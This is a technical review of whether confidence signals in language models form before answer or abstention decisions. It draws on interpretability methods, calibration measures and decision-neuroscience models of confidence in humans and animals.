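# Predecisional confidence signals in language models: testing whether confidence forms before an answer is chosen

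## What it means for confidence to come before a decision

A language model is a program that continues text. When it answers a question, researchers can also obtain from it an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. This estimate, called a confidence signal, may be the probability the model assigns to its answer, a rating it writes on request, or a pattern in its activations, the numbers the network computes to produce its output. Confidence signals are useful in fields such as medicine, where a doubtful answer usually does more harm than a refusal. They also bear on whether language models have metacognition, the ability to assess one's own cognitive performance and act on the assessment.

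Claims about metacognition depend on when confidence forms, because a model can use confidence to make a decision only if the confidence exists beforehand. Such a signal is predecisional. A signal is postdecisional if it forms after the decision or already carries the decision's outcome. Both terms require specifying the decision, since a model answering a question can face two.

### One question and two decisions

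In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked language models who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The models had four options: 1) Linus Pauling, 2) Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), 3) Kazuo Tanaka and 4) Golden Gate. Another model had written the wrong options: one similar to the right answer (Tanaka), one dissimilar (Pauling) and one unrelated (Golden Gate).

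The prompt begins with an instruction to reply with a single number, followed by the question, the options, and the word "Answer:". The final colon is the pre-answer token, where the model computes a probability for every possible continuation. The model then makes its answer choice by selecting one of the possible answers, for example by emitting "2".

The experimenter decides what happens after the model answers. In this study, the model received a fresh prompt containing the question, the options and its own answer, and had to rate its confidence using one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Another separate prompt repeated the question with a fifth option for not answering. The abstention decision is the choice between giving the chosen answer and withholding it.

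The model gives the rating after choosing "2" and before it sees an option to abstain. The rating is therefore postdecisional with respect to the answer, and because the model can already see its "2", that choice may well have shaped the rating. It is predecisional with respect to the abstention decision, which is the only sense in which Kumaran and colleagues use "pre-decisional". They do not claim that the rating comes before the answer.

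### How a transformer arrives at a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks). Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the usual task as left-to-right language modelling, which means predicting the next token from the tokens so far. To write more than one token, the program appends its output to the input and runs the prediction again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides call the "local argmax". The program can instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities.

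When a language model processes a sequence, a causal mask limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. The mask is needed because, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, a model with access to later words could predict the next word by simply copying it.

At every token position, the network carries a vector called the residual stream, which each layer updates. Attention moves information from one token's stream into another's, and the feedforward part processes one token at a time (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

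*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) relies on two consequences of the causal mask. First, the model's internal state at a token just after the answer cannot reflect a request for a rating that comes later in the text. Second, an answer pasted back into a prompt produces the same internal state as when the model first generated it, but only if everything before the answer is identical. Researchers can then study the moment of answering by replaying it. The ten-class rating prompt in the abstention study does not meet this condition because it opens with different instructions from the answering prompt, so the model processes even the words of the question anew.

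### Three senses of "before"

In the simplest sense, confidence comes before a decision if it appears at an earlier token position. The last word of the question comes before the options, and the pre-answer token comes before the answer. The causal mask prevents a signal at the pre-answer token from depending on the emitted answer.

Whether one signal could have informed another depends on layer as well as position. Within one pass through the network, the state at position p after layer ℓ can influence the state at a later position q only from layer ℓ+1 upwards. For example, a confidence signal that first appears at layer 30 of the last option precedes the pre-answer token in the text, but it cannot affect the first 30 layers at that token. It can reach those lower layers only through an emitted token, which the model processes from the first layer on the next pass.

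"Before" can also mean an earlier layer at the same position. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tracked how four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters ranked answer options from layer to layer. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the Qwen model, the ranking fluctuated until layer 25 and then mostly held. On a set of common-sense questions, this early readout was 26% accurate just before layer 25, about the same as guessing among four options, and 87% accurate at layer 25. The final output was 86% accurate.

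The Llama model's readout rose more gradually. On the same questions, it went from 24% to 63% at layer 18 of 32 and reached 80% only at the end, so a good part of the computation came after layer 18. These figures are rough because each dataset had only 100 questions. A chance-level reading from the logit lens is also ambiguous, since the answer may be absent or may be present in a form the output step cannot yet use. Still, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer formatted multiple-choice questions, points to the same region. It traced the selection of the answer symbol to one to three middle layers at the last token position.

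In the remaining sense of "before", the experimenter measures confidence in an earlier or separate prompt that lacks the abstention option, then offers that option in another prompt and checks whether the measured confidence predicts the response. The decision cannot affect the measurement, because the model has not yet faced it. The drawback is that the model computes its probabilities again when the abstention option appears. The number from the earlier prompt is not itself present in that run, so it serves as a proxy for whatever signal the run contains.

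### Choices that form before the model writes them

A confidence signal measured before the first answer token may still come after the choice of answer, if the model has already selected one internally. Testing this requires tools that work on activations. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict some quantity from activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the information is available at that position and layer, though the network may not use it. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream. If behaviour changes as predicted, activity along that direction can influence the behaviour, though the direction may encode more than the researcher intended. Activation patching, a related method, copies activations from one run into another.

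In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) applied probes and patching to two small models answering school science questions. At the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer", a probe could identify the option the model would choose. When they shuffled the options' letters but left the texts in place, the probe at the line break still tracked the position of the chosen text but no longer its letter. The letter became readable only close to the output. This suggests that the models first pick an option and attach the letter to it later.

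Wong and colleagues used patching to replace the part of the activation that the probe had used. This had a negligible effect on the output at the line break and a strong effect at the last token before the answer. The probe could therefore read the early signal, but that signal did not control the output by itself. The questions were also easy, so the model would mostly choose the correct option, and a probe could have detected either the correct option or the model's choice. These results reasonably suggest that the model has chosen by the end of the options, but they do not establish it.

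The gap between forming an answer and writing it can be much longer. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes a test on eight multiple-choice datasets in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote an explanation before its answer. A probe on the final colon of the prompt, at layer 18 of 32, predicted the eventual answer better than chance on every dataset. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) sets up the same kind of test at the colon of "Let's think step by step:". *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats earlier work as having established that models encode answers before generation. However, better-than-chance prediction is weak evidence that a model has settled on an answer, since it would also be possible if the model only leaned towards one.

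These findings bear on the pre-answer token, which Kumaran and colleagues, in the abstention study, describe as a point where the model "has not yet committed to a response". The model has not written an answer by then, but it may already have chosen one internally. The ranking of the options could settle in a middle layer at that token, and a confidence signal from a deeper layer would then follow the choice. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not trace rankings in Gemma 3 27B, the model Kumaran and colleagues probed, so its point of commitment remains unknown. A probe that predicts correctness does little by itself to show that confidence comes first, because correctness may depend partly on which answer is coming. Probes on activations from before generation also predict the content of the answer, as the literature review in *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) notes.

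When an answer is chosen also depends on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, the probabilities at the pre-answer token already determine the answer, whereas under random sampling it isn't determined until a token is drawn.

### Two ways to measure confidence

Calibrated confidence is the probability a model gives its chosen option, rescaled on separate questions to match the model's accuracy. Rescaling is necessary because raw probabilities are often too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended a simple correction, temperature scaling, which has since become the standard one. It divides every logit by the same positive number τ before the softmax:

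softmax(z/τ)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues arrived at τ = 4.1. The table applies that value to invented logits for the award question.

| Option | Logit z | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1) Linus Pauling | 4 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| 2) Michael Sugeno | 10 | 0.950 | 0.55 |
| 3) Kazuo Tanaka | 7 | 0.047 | 0.26 |
| 4) Golden Gate | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |

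Sugeno remains the top answer, but the model's confidence in it falls from 95% to 55%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that scaling by a positive number never changes the order of the options within a question, so the model's accuracy stays the same. The paper also distinguishes this use of temperature from the more familiar setting that controls how random a chatbot's text is. The calibration temperature is set using questions with known answers, while users generally adjust the chatbot setting by hand.

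The abstention study chose τ by minimising expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 questions that it did not use in the main experiments. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes ECE as the common measure of miscalibration. To calculate it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose one bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 80% are right, and another has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.5, of which 45% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. GPT-4o's ECE after scaling was 0.046.

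A confidence signal can have low expected calibration error (ECE) without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the test questions correctly, so a signal of 0.637 on every question would have an ECE of zero, even though it would be the same for correct and wrong answers. AUROC measures how well a signal separates the two, as the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. The constant signal scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect signal scores 1. GPT-4o's calibrated confidence scored 0.90.

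Kumaran and colleagues add that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged. This is true with two options but can fail with four, because AUROC compares confidence across questions and the top probability depends on how all the other options are spread. For example, suppose one question's three losing options each trail the winner by 3 logits, while another's trail by 1.8, 10 and 10. The first question has higher confidence at τ = 1 (0.87 against 0.86) but lower confidence at τ = 4.1 (0.41 against 0.55). The reported AUROC of 0.90 stands, since the researchers computed it at the temperature they used, but it may differ at other temperatures.

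Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked. Most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, so verbal confidence is the only direct measure many users can get. The abstention study divided the probability scale into ten equal classes, so "Likely" means a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. Its main analyses used these ratings without recalibration.

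Calibrated confidence comes from the same probabilities that select the answer, so under greedy decoding it is at best simultaneous with the choice. The verbal rating comes after the choice because it takes the finished answer as input. First-order and second-order accounts differ on whether the rating adds anything to the evidence behind the choice. In first-order accounts, one internal signal determines both the answer and the confidence, while in second-order accounts, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation.

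### What the confidence is about

Two confidence signals can also differ in what they measure. A signal might track whether the model can answer the question at all, how strongly the evidence favours one option over the others, or whether a particular answer is right. These could differ on the award question. A model that cannot recall the 2010 award could still strongly favour Sugeno, because Golden Gate is not a person and Pauling was a chemist. If it were then shown the answer "2", it might rate that answer highly for the same reason, or rate it low because it had reached it by elimination.

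How early a confidence signal can form depends on what the confidence is about. A sense of whether the question is answerable could form at the question's last word. Support for one listed option over another can form only after the model has read the options. Assessing a given answer requires that the model has already written the answer or formed it internally. In the abstention study, probes at the last question token, before the options, recovered almost no information about either calibrated or verbal confidence. Both measures therefore seem to depend on the options rather than reflect a general sense that the topic is familiar.

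Prompts can mix up the objects of confidence. In the abstention study, the prompt with the fifth option told the model to choose "5" if it saw no clearly correct answer. It also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Read literally, the prompt makes abstention depend on whether the question can be answered from the list. Calibrated confidence measures how far one option leads the others, and the ten-class rating measures confidence that one particular answer is correct. A model could be fairly sure that the list contains the right name and still have little idea which name it is.

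## What theories of decision-making say about the order

Researchers who study confidence in language models borrow much of their theory from decision neuroscience, where a person or animal judges a simple stimulus while experimenters record behaviour and brain activity. The theories differ on when confidence forms relative to the choice. In the simplest one, choice and confidence are both derived from the same internal quantity, so neither has to come first. In others, confidence uses evidence that arrives after the choice, or comes from a separate evaluation that treats the choice itself as evidence.

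### One quantity, two readings

Suppose that dots on a screen drift left or right and an observer has to name the direction. The theory of statistical decision confidence starts from the evidence in the stimulus, Δ, which is positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion. Stronger motion puts Δ further from zero. The observer has no direct access to Δ, only to a noisy internal version of it:

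d = Δ + ε

Here ε is random noise with variance σ². The observer answers "right" if d is positive and "left" if it is negative. Confidence is the probability that this answer is correct given d, written P(correct | d).

In the easiest case to work out, the motion always has the same strength, the two directions (+Δ and −Δ) are equally likely, and the noise follows a normal distribution. The likelihood of a particular d is then proportional to exp(−(d − Δ)²/2σ²) if the dots drift right and to exp(−(d + Δ)²/2σ²) if they drift left. Dividing one by the other gives the odds in favour of "right", exp(2Δd/σ²). Since the choice follows the sign of d, the odds in favour of the chosen answer are exp(2Δ|d|/σ²), which means that

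P(correct | d) = 1/(1 + exp(−2Δ|d|/σ²))

With Δ = σ = 1, confidence is 0.73 when |d| is 0.5 and 0.98 when |d| is 2. It never falls below 0.5, because an observer who thought the other direction more likely would have chosen it. If the strength of the motion varies from trial to trial, the observer has to average over the possible strengths, but confidence still rises with |d|.

The sign of d, which gives the choice, and its size, which gives the confidence, become available at the same moment. If an experimenter finds a signal that tracks |d| before the observer responds, confidence preceded the response. This doesn't show that confidence preceded the choice, because the sign of d was already available too. It also doesn't show that the observer assessed anything.

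When a language model chooses between two options, the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of one option minus the logit of the other, closely resembles d. Its sign determines the answer under greedy decoding, and calibrated confidence in that answer is 1/(1 + exp(−|LD|/τ)), which is the formula above with 1/τ in place of 2Δ/σ². Softmax gives this form to any two logits, whatever they encode, so the resemblance doesn't show that LD behaves like d, and researchers have to test whether it does.

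### The folded-X pattern

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that the average |d| on errors should fall as the stimulus gets stronger, while the average on correct trials should rise. For σ = 1, the average is Δ + φ(Δ)/Φ(Δ) on correct trials and φ(Δ)/(1 − Φ(Δ)) − Δ on errors, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the share of that distribution below a given value.

| Strength Δ | Share correct | Average size of d when correct | Average size of d when wrong |
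|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

An error on a strong stimulus requires a lot of noise in the wrong direction. Noise that large is rare, and it usually pushes d only just past zero, so the observer is wrong but unsure. Plotting |d| against stimulus strength gives a rising line for correct choices and a falling line for errors, a pattern researchers call the folded-X.

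Confidence itself follows this pattern only if the observer does not know how strong each stimulus is. The multiplier 2Δ/σ² in the confidence formula grows with Δ, so an observer who knew the strength on every trial would assign more confidence to a small |d| when the motion was strong. The average log-odds assigned to wrong answers would then rise from 0.64 at Δ = 0.5 to 1.49 at Δ = 2. The line still falls if the observer has to convert |d| into confidence the same way on every trial.

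### Evidence that arrives after the choice

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, separate the variable behind the choice, X_act, from the variable behind confidence, X_conf. In a first-order model the two are identical, as in statistical decision confidence. In a postdecisional model, confidence also includes evidence that arrived too late for the choice:

X_conf = X_act + X_new

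Suppose the motion is equally likely to be +1 or −1, σ is 1, and X_act is 0.3. The observer answers "right" with a confidence of 0.65. Another sample of −1.1 then brings the total to −0.8, and confidence in "right" drops to 0.17. The observer now believes the answer was probably wrong, which could not happen if confidence used only X_act.

Fleming and Daw describe a well-known version, the two-stage dynamic signal detection model that Pleskac and Busemeyer published in 2010. In this model, the decision variable keeps accumulating evidence after the choice, and the confidence rating depends on where that variable then stands relative to a set of criteria. The rating is therefore postdecisional, although it depends partly on evidence accumulated before the choice. A measurement taken at the moment of choice would correlate with the later rating but would not be the same thing.

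Fleming and Daw doubt that evidence accumulated after the decision explains every case. People sometimes detect their own errors very quickly, and an electrical signal on the scalp marks an error at around the time of the response, which suggests that evidence against the choice was building up in parallel. A language model that answers a question and then rates its answer usually receives no new facts in between, so any new evidence (X_new) would have to come from further computation on text it already has.

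### A separate evaluation

Fleming and Daw's own proposal is a second-order model, which they introduce with two people watching the same stimulus. One person, the actor, chooses a direction. The other, the rater, sees the stimulus and the actor's choice and estimates how likely the choice is to be right. Each has a noisy sample of the evidence, X_act for the actor and X_conf for the rater. Three numbers describe how the samples relate: the noise in each, σ_act and σ_conf, and their correlation ρ. The rater combines what X_conf indicates about the stimulus with what the choice *a* reveals about the sample that the rater cannot see:

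P(direction | X_conf, *a*) ∝ P(direction | X_conf) × P(*a* | X_conf, direction)

Fleming and Daw suggest that a single person does the same with their own choices. If the samples are independent (ρ = 0), both noise levels are 1 and the motion is +1 or −1, the actor is right 84% of the time. When the rater's sample is zero, it favours neither direction, so confidence rests on the choice alone and is 0.84. A sample of size 1 in favour of the choice raises confidence to 0.98, and one against it lowers confidence to 0.42. The rater can therefore detect an error. As ρ approaches 1 and the noise levels become equal, this ability disappears and the model reduces to the first-order one.

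*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. It treats the probabilities of the answer tokens as X_act and looks for a separate evaluative signal after the answer. With more than two options, confidence below 0.5 doesn't show that the model has detected an error, because the leading answer among four can have a probability of 0.4. Error detection requires the evaluation to rate another answer above the chosen one.

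The second-order model also implies that the order of choice and confidence rating matters, because the choice is itself evidence that a person who rates confidence first lacks. Fleming and Daw predict that ratings given after the choice will separate right answers from wrong ones better and will be lower on average, whereas a first-order model without new evidence predicts no difference. They found the better separation in published data from an anagram task, and *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports it in two further experiments. The drop in average confidence was less consistent.

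The folded-X pattern does not show whether confidence came with the choice or after it, because first-order, postdecisional and second-order models all produced it in Fleming and Daw's simulations. In the first-order model, the pattern appears because the experimenter plots confidence against a stimulus strength that the observer does not know. In the other two, stronger stimuli also provide more evidence that a wrong choice was wrong.

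A separate confidence process can also run during the decision. Li and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network*, built a model in which dedicated "confidence neurons" estimate confidence while the decision is still in progress, by detecting how steeply the activity of decision neurons is rising.

### Confidence in animals before they opt out

Animals can't describe their confidence, so experimenters infer it from behaviour. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) trained rats to sort odours into two categories and varied how close each odour was to the boundary between them. They combined neural recordings with a computational model of confidence, and their study is one of the standard sources for the folded-X. Neuroscience News' *Gambling with Confidence* describes later work,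 which found that rats need the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, to match how long they wait for a reward to how confident they are. A rat waiting for its reward has already chosen, so its confidence only needs to form before it decides to give up and leave.

*Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons* (Kiani and Shadlen, 2009) timed the signal more precisely. Two monkeys watched moving dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds, waited, and then looked at one of two targets to report the direction. A correct report earned a drink. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared 500 to 750 milliseconds after the dots vanished. Looking at this "sure target" always earned a drink, but it was only about 80% as large. The monkeys didn't know during the motion whether the sure target would appear, so they had to judge the direction on every trial.

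The monkeys chose the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief. At almost every level of difficulty, they were more accurate when they turned it down than when it wasn't offered. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because opting out only when a stimulus looked hard wouldn't have improved their accuracy within a given level of difficulty. The improvement also held when the monkeys saw the same sequence of dots again, which points to variation inside the animal.

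Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the brain involved in planning eye movements. These neurons fired more as evidence built up for the target they represented and less as it built up for the opposite one. On trials where the monkey later took the sure target, the neurons' activity was already at an intermediate level in the 200 milliseconds before that target appeared. The activity varied less than a mixture of high and low trials would, so the intermediate level was not simply an average of the two. After Kiani and Shadlen removed the average effect of motion strength and direction, the remaining fluctuations still predicted whether the monkey would take the sure target.

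The signal therefore preceded the decision to opt out, but it did not precede the choice of direction, because the same neurons carried both. Another 19 neurons, which represented the sure target's location, gave no such information until that target appeared, so the monkeys do not seem to have treated the task as a three-way choice from the start. The abstention study in the previous section has the same structure.

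Kiani and Shadlen explained their results with a model that accumulates evidence until the total reaches a limit or the stimulus ends. In the model, confidence depends on the accumulated evidence and the decision time. They fitted three parameters to the sure-target choices and to accuracy on trials without the sure target. The model then predicted accuracy on trials where the monkeys declined the sure target, with an R² of 0.95. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes an artificial neural network that similarly came to represent decisions and confidence through a common decision variable.

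Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, studied monkeys that could respond as soon as they were ready. A decoder using LIP activity from 150 to 50 milliseconds before the eye movement separated correct from wrong choices with an AUROC of 0.72, while a decoder using only gaze position reached 0.57. The monkeys never expressed confidence in this task, so the decoded signal is only a candidate for what they might have used to judge it. On average, the neurons reach the level that marks a completed decision about 100 milliseconds before the eye movement, in the middle of the decoding window, so the signal may coincide with the choice even though it precedes the eye movement.

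It is difficult to determine when a choice is made. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) describes monkeys trained to look at a neutral target once they had finished deciding, and to report the direction only later. Experiments on language models have no equivalent of that first signal, so researchers must use the model's activations to infer when it commits to an answer.

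Human data don't always fit the folded-X either. Zylberberg and Shadlen compared their decoded signal with an experiment in which people reported direction and confidence in a single movement. In the participant they present as representative, confidence rose with motion strength even on errors. One possible reason is that people decide faster when the motion is strong, so an observer who takes decision time into account behaves more like one who knows Δ. The absence of the falling line therefore doesn't prove that confidence is irrational. The decoded LIP signal lacked that line too.

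### Do answer logits behave like a decision variable?

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested whether LD behaves like d. In their main tasks, a model looked at images and judged which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or more round. They tested three models that answered immediately (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B) and one that reasoned first (Gemini Flash 3).

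These models produce identical logits whenever they are given the same image, so repeating an image gives no equivalent of ε. The researchers instead made many images at each strength that differed in irrelevant details, such as the exact noise pattern or a shift of a few pixels. The variation in LD across those images stands in for the noise in an animal's brain.

If LD behaves like d, the model should choose an option more often as the evidence for it increases, and LD should move in the same direction. Almost any preference score that follows the stimulus would meet these two predictions, so the test depends mainly on two others: at a fixed evidence strength, answers with a larger |LD| should be right more often, and |LD| should show the folded-X.

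Qwen's results matched all four predictions in all three image tasks. In the contrast task, stimulus strength alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.864, |LD| alone reached 0.907, and the two together reached 0.926. The effect of |LD| remained among images of similar strength. The other models mostly gave the same result. The table shows how |LD| changed with stimulus strength in some of the tests. The units differ between rows, so only the signs can be compared.

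| Task | Model | Slope when correct | Slope when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Contrast | Gemma 3 12B | +48.74 | flat |
| Contrast | Gemini Flash 3 | +13.84 | −19.10 |
| Circle size | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| City population | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| City population | Gemma 3 12B | +0.68 | −0.59 |
| Counting in blurred scenes | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +0.35 | +0.06 |
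| Counting in blurred scenes | Gemini Flash 3 | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| Finding an object in blurred scenes | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| Finding an object in blurred scenes | Gemini Flash 3 | +0.62 | +0.14 |

These results exclude Gemma 4's size task because its accuracy was 50.9%, close to guessing. The shape task measures strength from each model's own boundary between "angular" and "round", so an error there means the model departed from its usual judgement, not from an outside standard.

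In the population task, Qwen had to choose which of two cities has more inhabitants, and it got 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons right. This task is closer to the factual questions in the abstention study. The folded-X appeared, but |LD| separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. A signal can therefore have the predicted shape and still poorly predict whether a particular answer is correct.

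The full pattern did not appear in complex visual reasoning. Qwen and Gemini viewed computer-generated scenes of coloured objects, blurred to varying degrees, and answered questions such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects. Adding |LD| to the amount of blur still improved predictions of correctness, raising the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072. But |LD| on errors did not clearly fall as the images became sharper. The slope was roughly flat in three of the four tests and slightly positive when Qwen counted.

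Kumaran and colleagues do not count this as evidence against the theory. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so there is no signed Δ from which to derive the folded-X, and a model might rely on evidence that the experimenters did not measure. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that the positive results cannot be extended to tasks where Δ is unknown. Those tasks include most questions that people ask language models, such as the one about the Frank Rosenblatt Award.

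Even in the simple tasks, the tests cannot show whether |LD| represents a probability or the strength of the evidence. With Δ = 1 and |d| = 1, the chance of being right is 0.88 if the noise σ is 1 but 0.62 if σ is 2. A signal that represents probability would change with the noise, whereas one that represents raw evidence would stay at 1. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary reliability and strength independently, but this study varied them together.

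The study also included an abstention test, in which Qwen saw a contrast image again with its earlier answer. It was told to give the user that answer, or to abstain if the answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct. Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials, and the answers it kept were 99.95% correct, compared with 92.2% overall. |LD| predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, better than stimulus strength at 0.796. Adding stimulus strength to |LD| raised the AUROC only to 0.843.

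The paper calls this policy near-optimal, which fairly describes how Qwen ranked its answers but not the threshold it used for withholding them. The answers it withheld were 91.2% correct, far above the 60% in the instruction. Qwen's decisions agreed on 91.6% of trials with a rule that withholds the answers with the lowest |LD|, but two unrelated policies that each abstain 87.7% of the time would already agree on about 78%.

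The test places confidence before the decision to abstain but not before the choice of answer, since LD comes from the logits that select the answer. The results fit the view that one quantity supports both the choice and the confidence in it, though the researchers accept that a model may also evaluate its answer separately afterwards.

### Monitoring, control and what early confidence can prove

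In *Metacognition*, Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012) distinguish monitoring, which is assessing one's own cognition, from control, which is acting on that assessment. The two have different timing requirements.

Monitoring doesn't require confidence before the answer. A person who notices a slip of the tongue just after making it is monitoring their speech, and in the second-order model the rater does better after the choice than before it. Early confidence is not sufficient for monitoring either. A balance scale tips towards the heavier side, at an angle that depends on the difference in weight. The direction corresponds to the sign of d and the angle to its size, but nobody would say that the scale assesses its own judgement. If a probe finds something like |d| inside a language model, the model may be like the scale unless another part of it uses the signal.

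Confidence can control a decision only if it forms before that decision. Confidence that forms after an answer is chosen can still guide whether to abstain, but it is too late to guide whether to think longer or look something up before answering. A signal that forms early enough may still have almost no effect on the output, like the early trace of the chosen option that Wong and colleagues found.

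The argument that uses order as evidence of metacognition has four steps. First, a signal predicts whether the model's answer is right. Second, the signal exists before the abstention decision, so that decision cannot have produced it. Third, changing the signal changes how often the model abstains. Fourth, the model therefore monitors its performance and uses the result to control its behaviour. Order supports only the second step. It shows that the confidence is not a rationalisation of a decision already made, but it does not rule out a common cause, such as an unfamiliar word in the question that both lowers confidence and triggers abstention. To rule out a common cause, researchers need to intervene on the signal.

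Even with a successful intervention, the conclusion depends on what one counts as monitoring. Kiani and Shadlen argue that their monkeys needed no metacognition, because they could have learned by association that intermediate LIP activity often precedes a missed reward and chosen the sure target accordingly. Kepecs and Mainen (2012) take a broader view in *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals*, describing confidence judgements as a central example of metacognition and arguing that the behaviour of trained animals can reveal them without self-report. Researchers could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether a decision variable that guides opting out counts as metacognition.

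### Does the signal only register difficulty?

A more deflationary reading is that the signal reflects the question's apparent difficulty, not the model's own performance. The model may have learned that certain kinds of question are hard, perhaps because they involve obscure names or long chains of conditions, and it abstains when it meets one. Such a signal would form early and predict errors, and changing it would change abstention. People may well base their confidence on cues in the stimulus too. Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, list heuristics of this kind alongside measures based on probability and on the strength of the evidence.

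This objection applies more strongly to an early signal than to a late one, because a signal at the last word of the question cannot yet reflect the merits of a particular answer. Confidence that forms earlier can guide more decisions, but it is harder to show that it is about the answer.

The usual reply is to hold difficulty constant. Kiani and Shadlen did this most convincingly by repeating identical stimuli, so any difference between the trials that the monkeys kept and the rest must have come from the monkeys. Comparing |LD| at fixed strength follows the same logic, and the study of blurred scenes also controlled for the number of objects, their variety and how crowded they were. |LD| still added information in every model that the researchers could estimate.

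The reply is weaker for language models than for monkeys. Identical images give identical logits, so Kumaran and colleagues could not repeat a stimulus and measure how confidence varied. They instead varied irrelevant details of the images, but those details are part of the input. Two contrast images can have the same Δ even though one contains a noise pattern that makes it harder to judge. The analysis rules out that |LD| tracks only the difficulty the experimenters measured, but it cannot rule out that |LD| also tracks how hard each individual image is.

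When a deterministic model computes its answer in a single pass, any confidence signal inside it is a function of the input, so even perfect self-knowledge would look like sensitivity to features of the question. The signal could, however, track either difficulty for models in general or difficulty for this model in particular. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, while others are hard only for a model that never learned a particular fact. If the signal predicted the model's own errors no better than those of other models, that would support the view that it tracks only general difficulty. That view would be much harder to defend if the signal picked out questions that this model gets wrong and others get right.

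## Asking models for confidence before and after they answer

The simplest way to study when confidence forms is to vary when a model states it. An experimenter can ask for a confidence rating when the model has seen only the question, ask again after it has answered, and check both ratings against its accuracy. This method needs no access to activations, so it also works on commercial models. However, it controls only what the model has written, and an answer may already have formed internally when the model gives the first rating.

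### P(IK) and P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) defined an early version of each rating in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the probability a model gives to a particular answer being correct. The model first answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. A new prompt then repeats the question with that answer and asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)".

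Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers. But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that independent samples often repeat the same error, so agreement among them is a poor substitute for confidence stated along with the answer.

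P(IK), short for "I know", is the predicted chance that the model will answer correctly, given only the question. Kadavath and colleagues added a second output to the network and trained it on whether the model's own answers were correct, using 30 sampled answers per question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which pushed the output towards 0.67. Because the training changed the whole network, the results show that a model can learn to predict whether it will answer correctly, but not that the original model already had such a signal.

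After training on trivia, the largest model's P(IK) predicted which new trivia questions the model usually got right, with an AUROC of 0.86. On other tasks, the AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for writing Python functions, 0.62 for school maths problems and 0.61 for completing stories. P(IK) also depended on context. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the one in Idaho.

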